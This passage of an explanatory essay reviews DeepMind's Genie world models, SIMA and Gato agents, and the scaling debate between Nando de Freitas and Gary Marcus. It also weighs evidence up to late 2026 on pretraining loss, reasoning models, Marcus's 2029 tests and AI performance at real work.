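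The codes could also help train an agent. The team used Genie to label videos of an expert playing CoinRun, a platform game that was almost certainly not in Genie's training data, and trained a policy to predict the codes. They then needed only 200 examples of the expert's real actions to match the codes to buttons. The policy completed as many levels as one trained entirely on the expert's real actions.

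Larger dynamics models also predicted video better, with the loss falling at each increase in size from 40 million to 2.7 billion parameters. This is evidence that scale improves world models, but it isn't direct evidence about agents that train in them. Genie was also far from usable for training agents, because it had a memory of only 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play, and generated about one frame a second.

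### Genie 2, 3 and 4

Later versions improved quickly on both counts. Genie 2 turned a single image into a 3D world with keyboard and mouse controls. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024), in *Genie 2*, reported that its worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute, though most of their examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. Genie 3 added real-time play from a text prompt, at 24 frames a second, and let the user change the weather or add objects by typing. According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, and its visual memory reaches back about one minute. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, introduced the current version on 27 October 2026, with sound, more natural human movement and Gemini models that help to steer events. But it supports only around a minute of continuous interaction, less than Genie 3. Google DeepMind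 also acknowledges on its *Genie 4* page that objects and visual details can drift, especially in longer sessions, after several edits or when the user moves around.

Drift is hard to avoid because Genie 3 does not store the positions of objects. An ordinary game engine does, so a tower is still there when the player turns back to it. Genie 3 generates each frame from the description, the earlier frames and the user's actions, so the tower reappears only if the network draws it again correctly. Small mistakes feed into later frames and accumulate.

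### Is a convincing world good enough to learn in?

In DeepMind's case for Genie, Parker-Holder and colleagues argue that a lack of rich and varied environments has held back the training of general agents. People have to build each commercial game by hand, while a world model can generate an unlimited number of new worlds. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call such models a "key stepping stone" to AGI for this reason. AdA's results lend some support to the claim that agents need varied environments, since a larger network stopped helping when it trained only in an empty room.

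In TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'*, Eric Hal Schwartz objects that creating convincing fake worlds doesn't mean AI understands the real one. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) questions whether Genie 4 maintains a reliable world or mainly predicts what one should look like next. Someone might walk round a castle and come back to find a tower where there had been only sky. A film-maker could accept that, but a designer who needs a lasting world could not.

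Abi Raad and colleagues on DeepMind's SIMA team had raised a similar problem in 2024. They wrote that learned simulations were hard to scale to varied, visually complex environments that had to stay consistent for a long time, but that an imperfect model could still be valuable.

Zhu notes that a model need only reproduce the properties of reality that matter for its purpose. That seems right, and which properties matter depends on the skill the agent is learning. An agent learning to walk towards a mushroom loses little if a tree behind it changes shape. But if it's learning to fetch a tool that it left in another room, the tool has to be there when it returns. Errors in the physics could be worse, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever works in the simulation, including moves that would fail anywhere else.

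In SIMA 2's experiment in Genie 3, the practice and test scenes looked very different, which is good evidence that the agent learned more than the layout of particular streets. But Genie 3 generated both, so any systematic mistake in its physics would have appeared in the test as well. The experiment therefore leaves open whether training in generated worlds improves an agent's performance outside them. A stronger test would train an agent in generated worlds and then measure its progress in an ordinary game or on a robot.

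### Robots and vehicles

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) announcement describes navigation and tool use as building blocks for future robots, and says the agent offers a strong path towards them. So far this is a hope, as DeepMind's publications on SIMA and Genie give no success rate for a physical robot or a vehicle. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University (NYU), was open-minded about SIMA 2's potential for robotics in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, but said that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games".

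Of the DeepMind agents discussed so far, only Gato has measured results on a real robot. Those results provide little evidence about whether training on games helps with robotics, because data from the same domain helped Gato most.

In robotics, Genie has been used only to generate video. Bruce and colleagues trained a separate version of the first Genie on recordings of robot arms. Its codes came to represent movements such as up, down and left, and it learned how a bag of crisps deforms when the arm touches it. The researchers measured the quality of the video but did not use the model to control an arm. In Google DeepMind's demonstration of Genie 4, Gemini 4 Argon plans a simulated robot's task step by step while Genie 4 renders the result.

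Google has also shown a real robot performing a task after practice in simulation. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Argon controlled Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, as it learned to step on the pedal of a bin and throw away drinks cans. Argon practised on a copy of the bin that it built in MuJoCo, a conventional physics simulator. The demonstration covers one skill, and it doesn't show whether practice in a Genie world would carry over to a real robot, because MuJoCo calculates motion from explicit physical rules. Rao also reports that Argon scored 87% on ERQA, but that benchmark tests reasoning about physical problems, not control of a robot.

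Bruce and colleagues cite GAIA-1, a world model for autonomous driving that learns from video with text and action labels. A model that generates plausible traffic does not necessarily make a car drive better, and none of DeepMind's SIMA or Genie tests involved driving a real car.

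## "The Game is Over": de Freitas's claim and the replies

On 13 May 2022 the technology site The Next Web ran an opinion piece by its columnist Tristan Greene, *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI*. Greene used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean an AI that could do and learn anything a human could, given the same access. Greene admired Gato but compared it to a console that stores 600 different games, rather than one game that someone can play in 600 ways. Greene thought neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had solved the first problem, building an AI that learns new things without training, and that AGI therefore seemed unlikely within our lifetimes.

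De Freitas answered the next day in a short Twitter thread, which The Next Web reprinted. He began, "My opinion: It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Models, he said, had to become bigger, safer, more efficient and faster at sampling (producing output). They also needed smarter memory, more modalities (kinds of input and output) and "INNOVATIVE DATA", and his list ended with "on/offline". He wrote that solving these "scaling challenges" would deliver AGI. He thought research on them was still necessary but "philosophy about symbols" was not, because large networks have no trouble creating and manipulating symbols.

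### What de Freitas meant by scale

De Freitas makes three claims in the thread: that AGI needs no new paradigm, that the remaining problems are the ones on his list, and that neural networks can handle symbols without special mechanisms. Any one of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

Much of the list matches Gato's weaknesses. DeepMind had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time. Its memory covered about three seconds of an Atari game, and it learned only from recordings. "On/offline" probably refers to this last weakness, since researchers call learning from recordings "offline" and learning from live interaction "online". If so, de Freitas's list included reinforcement learning from the start.

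De Freitas's example of useful research was S4, a type of network that handles long sequences without a transformer's attention, so he counted even a new architecture as work on scale. That makes his claim more reasonable than the slogan, but also harder to refute, because someone might reach goals like "smarter memory" and "innovative data" through a discovery that most researchers would call a new paradigm.

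Gato itself was weak evidence for de Freitas's claim. Its larger versions did better on tasks they had trained on, but pretraining did not help it with an unfamiliar Atari game.

### Marcus's argument

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had argued for years that AI needed a different approach, read the thread the morning it appeared and replied in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He called de Freitas's position "Scaling-Uber-Alles" but admitted the name was "not entirely fair", because de Freitas knew that bigger models would not be enough. Marcus objected that none of the other ideas on de Freitas's list, apart perhaps from "smarter memory", came from psychology, linguistics or philosophy.

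He argues that current systems make errors no sensible person would make, that these errors show the systems don't comprehend what they are doing, and that enormous increases in data and parameters have not removed them. He concludes that researchers should learn from how people reason, understand the physical world and acquire language.

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 did get the arrangement wrong when asked for "a red cube on top of a blue cube", and Marcus took this as proof that networks did not handle symbolic descriptions as easily as de Freitas said. But Marcus also mentions that an earlier model did better on the same request, which counts equally against the ideas that newer systems improve at everything and that a neural network can't do it. Gato's robot arm offers better evidence for Marcus. DeepMind fine-tuned it on hundreds of new demonstrations to get from stacking red on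 blue to stacking blue on green, whereas a system with a working rule for "X on Y" would only need to know the new colours.

Marcus's inference from errors to a lack of comprehension is weaker. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had used to criticize the language model GPT-3. The child got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%. Five-year-olds reason worse than adults but aren't missing a part of the brain. Alexander tested only one child, and similar scores could come from very different processes, but the example still shows that wrong answers alone can't establish that a faculty is absent.

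Alexander and Marcus were partly talking about different things when they argued over whether scaling removes errors. Alexander pointed out that most of the failures Marcus had listed for GPT-2 disappeared in GPT-3. Marcus accepted that the newer model was more likely to answer any given question correctly, but said it was still easy to find new questions it got wrong. He offered to bet that he and his colleague Ernest Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed. Both could be right, because a model that fails one question in a hundred is far better than one that fails half of them, but a determined critic will still find its mistakes in an afternoon.

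Alexander based his own case on the trend in model size. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion. He estimated 100 trillion for the human brain, a thousand times more than GPT-3, though he called that figure "irresponsible". If reasoning had improved with each increase so far, he saw no reason to be sure that it would stop short of human level. That is a good reply to the claim that scaling can't work, but it doesn't show that scaling will work, and Alexander put himself close to 50-50 on whether reasoning of this kind simply emerges in larger networks.

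Even if comprehension was missing, it doesn't follow that studying human cognition would supply it. Marcus himself said that the chess computer Deep Blue and AlphaGo owed little to human intelligence. But he regarded board games as a special case, and cited the Wright brothers, who learned from how birds control their flight without copying them. The two sides disagreed about whether AI is more like chess or more like flight, so the analogy can't settle the dispute.

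### Replies from other researchers

Greene replied to the thread after Marcus's essay appeared, and quoted the essay. Greene repeated the console comparison and argued that AGI was decades, perhaps centuries, away because neither Gato nor GPT-3 could produce solid results consistently. A few weeks later, in *The long uncertain road to artificial general intelligence* (2022), Greene called for "an entirely new conceptual approach" and guessed that AGI would arrive around the early-to-mid 2100s.

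Some DeepMind researchers also had doubts. Marcus quotes one of them, Murray Shanahan, who saw "very little in Gato" to suggest that scaling alone would reach human-level generalisation. MIT Technology Review's *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model misses what's actually cool about it* reports how two of Gato's other creators responded when asked about de Freitas's claim. Jackie Kay compared such forecasts to predicting the stock market, and Scott Reed said only that "hopefully we get there someday".

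The magazine thought the excitement obscured a smaller but real advance, because Gato, unlike AlphaZero, learned its tasks together and retained them all. Jacob Andreas of MIT told the magazine that this was still a long way from adapting to tasks unlike those in the training data. The evidence on Gato supports Andreas, since the model could do little with a new task before fine-tuning.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took a position between the two camps. In a thread of 17 May, reported in The Decoder's *General AI through scaling*, he called scaling necessary but not sufficient. Machines would also have to learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do, predict the effects of their actions, cope with uncertainty, and plan by breaking a large task into smaller ones. Nobody yet knew how to do this. LeCun wanted all of it to be compatible with gradient-based learning,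 the standard way of training neural networks, so he was not calling for the symbolic methods that Marcus favours. Genie, which inferred players' actions from unlabelled video, later addressed part of his list. LeCun still held his view in January 2025, when he said that further scaling of text-based models alone would not suffice, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence*. De Freitas could agree with that statement, since he had asked for more modalities.

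O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* used a mountain analogy to make the general objection that reaching base camp doesn't show that the same route leads to the summit, especially if nobody can see the summit.

Marcus wrote later in 2022 that de Freitas "never replied" to his criticisms, and no public reply seems to exist. De Freitas has since left DeepMind. Microsoft AI's *Nando de Freitas* (2025) describes him as a vice president working on multimodal AI. He does not appear to have publicly revisited his claim that the game is over.

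### Marcus's tests for 2029

At the end of May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider about AGI*. Within a week other people had raised Marcus's side to $500,000, but Musk had not answered. Marcus predicted five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029, and he would lose if AI managed at least three. In 2024 he added that a single system had to do all three.

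| Marcus's test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives | Depends on the pass mark, which Marcus did not set |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Depends on the pass mark |
| Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | Not met by any published demonstration |
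| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert | Not settled |
| Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Close, and arguably met |

The best evidence on the last test is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's Claude in November 2026. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Writing a new proof in Lean is probably harder than translating an old one. But Marcus asked for arbitrary proofs, and one success in one area, with an expert guiding the work, doesn't show that AI can handle them.

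The same proof is partly relevant to the code test, because it is over a thousand times longer than Marcus required and the checker guarantees that it is correct. But ordinary software has no such checker, and Alpöge is far from the non-expert user in Marcus's test. The kitchen test looks furthest from being met. A cook in an unfamiliar kitchen needs hundreds of skills, and Google's demonstration showed a robot learning only one, opening a pedal bin, with a single bin.

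The tests need agreed questions and scores before they can decide the bet, because the result depends so much on how a judge interprets words such as "accurately" and "reliably". A lenient judge could pass current models on films, novels and proofs, which would mean Marcus had already lost, while a strict judge might not pass them on anything.

### Has scaling failed?

Marcus later became blunter than he had been in his 2022 essay. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) declared that pure scaling had not worked. OpenAI still had no GPT-5, and Grok 3, which Musk said had used 15 times the computing power of Grok 2, could not properly label the parts of a bicycle. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, published in December 2025, Marcus called for world models, work on causality, and neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbolic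 rules.

Marcus's 2025 article quotes de Freitas as the believer in pure scaling, but cuts the quotation off after "compute efficient" and replaces the words about sampling, memory, modalities and innovative data with "[etc]". In 2022 Marcus had admitted that de Freitas wanted more than size. By 2025 he was refuting the simpler claim that adding data and chips is enough. Plenty of people in the industry held that view, but de Freitas did not quite express it in his thread.

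The omission matters because, after 2022, developers improved language models by using reinforcement learning to train them to work through a problem in steps before answering. These reasoning models also use more computing power when they answer (test-time compute). Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dates the change differently for different companies. On Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025.

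A defender of de Freitas can say that this was the programme he described, with new data, better use of memory and online learning all applied to large networks. Marcus can say that nobody would have needed a second stage if pretraining had been enough. Each is right about the claim he has in mind. Marcus described test-time compute as "a new thing to try to scale", which comes close to conceding the broader version of de Freitas's claim. DeepMind's game agents fit the same pattern. Gemini models almost always failed at SIMA 2's games until DeepMind trained them on gameplay. Text and images alone were not enough, but the missing part was another kind of data and practice.

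Pretraining has also continued to improve. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. This is the same kind of loss that Gato's training minimised, averaged over the tokens. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, is the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the earlier rate cuts perplexity by about 2% a year and the later one by about 14%.

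In late 2022 Marcus suggested that scaling might end because data or computing power ran out. Neither shortage had stopped pretraining by late 2026. But the curve can't show how much of the gain came from size and how much from better methods. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If gw is right, Marcus mistook one company's delay for a limit of the method when he wrote his 2025 article. The seven-fold figure would also partly reflect catching up, making it a poor guide to the future.

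Lower loss is also not the same as greater ability. Marcus complained in 2022 that predicting words is not comprehension. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, though he regards the loss as a good forecast of a model's strength after pretraining. Yet two broad indexes of capability show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens.

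Tests on ordinary work give Marcus more support. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI had six recent models do tasks from its own staff's jobs and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the important findings.

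These errors are less absurd than those of 2022, however, and the top score has risen. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average of 65% for the two leading models, one of which was Claude Fable 5.1. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 82% in November. If the two rounds are comparable, that is a large gain from one version to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%, although it roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's benchmark index, so benchmark scores leave out something that matters at work.

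### Facts and definitions

In 2022, Alexander gave a 90% chance that the first widely accepted AGI would descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3. He gave a 66% chance that it would also do so without a deliberate addition of the neurosymbolic kind Marcus proposed. He gave only a 40% chance that it would need no further paradigm shift, beyond necessities such as sensors and longer memory. This last claim is the closest to de Freitas's, so although Alexander was one of Marcus's best-known critics, he thought de Freitas's position was more likely false than true.

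Since then the 90% claim has held up well, as the leading systems all descend from that work. The 40% claim depends on whether reinforcement learning for reasoning counts as a paradigm shift. No experiment can settle that, because people who agree on exactly how a reasoning model works can still disagree about whether to call it a paradigm shift.

The Riemann proof raises the same difficulty about symbols. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but stresses that it needed Alpöge's guidance, the symbolic system Lean and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics written by people. He counts it as a success for combining networks with symbolic tools. But de Freitas wrote in 2022 that symbols are "tools in the world" which large networks can create and manipulate, and a network writing millions of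 lines of Lean fits that description very well. The facts have changed since 2022, when Marcus could say that simple symbolic descriptions still defeated the best systems, and nobody can say that about a system that helped write this proof.

Marcus also compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, a special-purpose feat that didn't generalise. The comparison is poor in that Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model. It is better when applied to checking, because Lean can immediately check whether a step is valid, and few other fields have anything like it. Marcus predicted in 2024 that methods relying on such checks would help mathematics more than other subjects, and Epoch's results on research and planning are consistent with that.

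The main factual question still open between the two sides is therefore how far models' reliability extends beyond fields with automatic checks. A model that met Epoch's employee standard across most of its tasks, or cooked dinner in a kitchen it had never seen, would count heavily against Marcus. Several more years of larger models and more reinforcement learning with little progress on such work would count against de Freitas, even on his broad list.

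They would still need to agree on what AGI is. Marcus thinks it requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's, while LeCun says there is no such thing, because even people are specialised. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about the use of AI, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", in November 2026. Marcus wrote in the same month that AGI had not arrived, arguing that a true AGI would have proved the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge. Hardly any human mathematician could meet that standard either.
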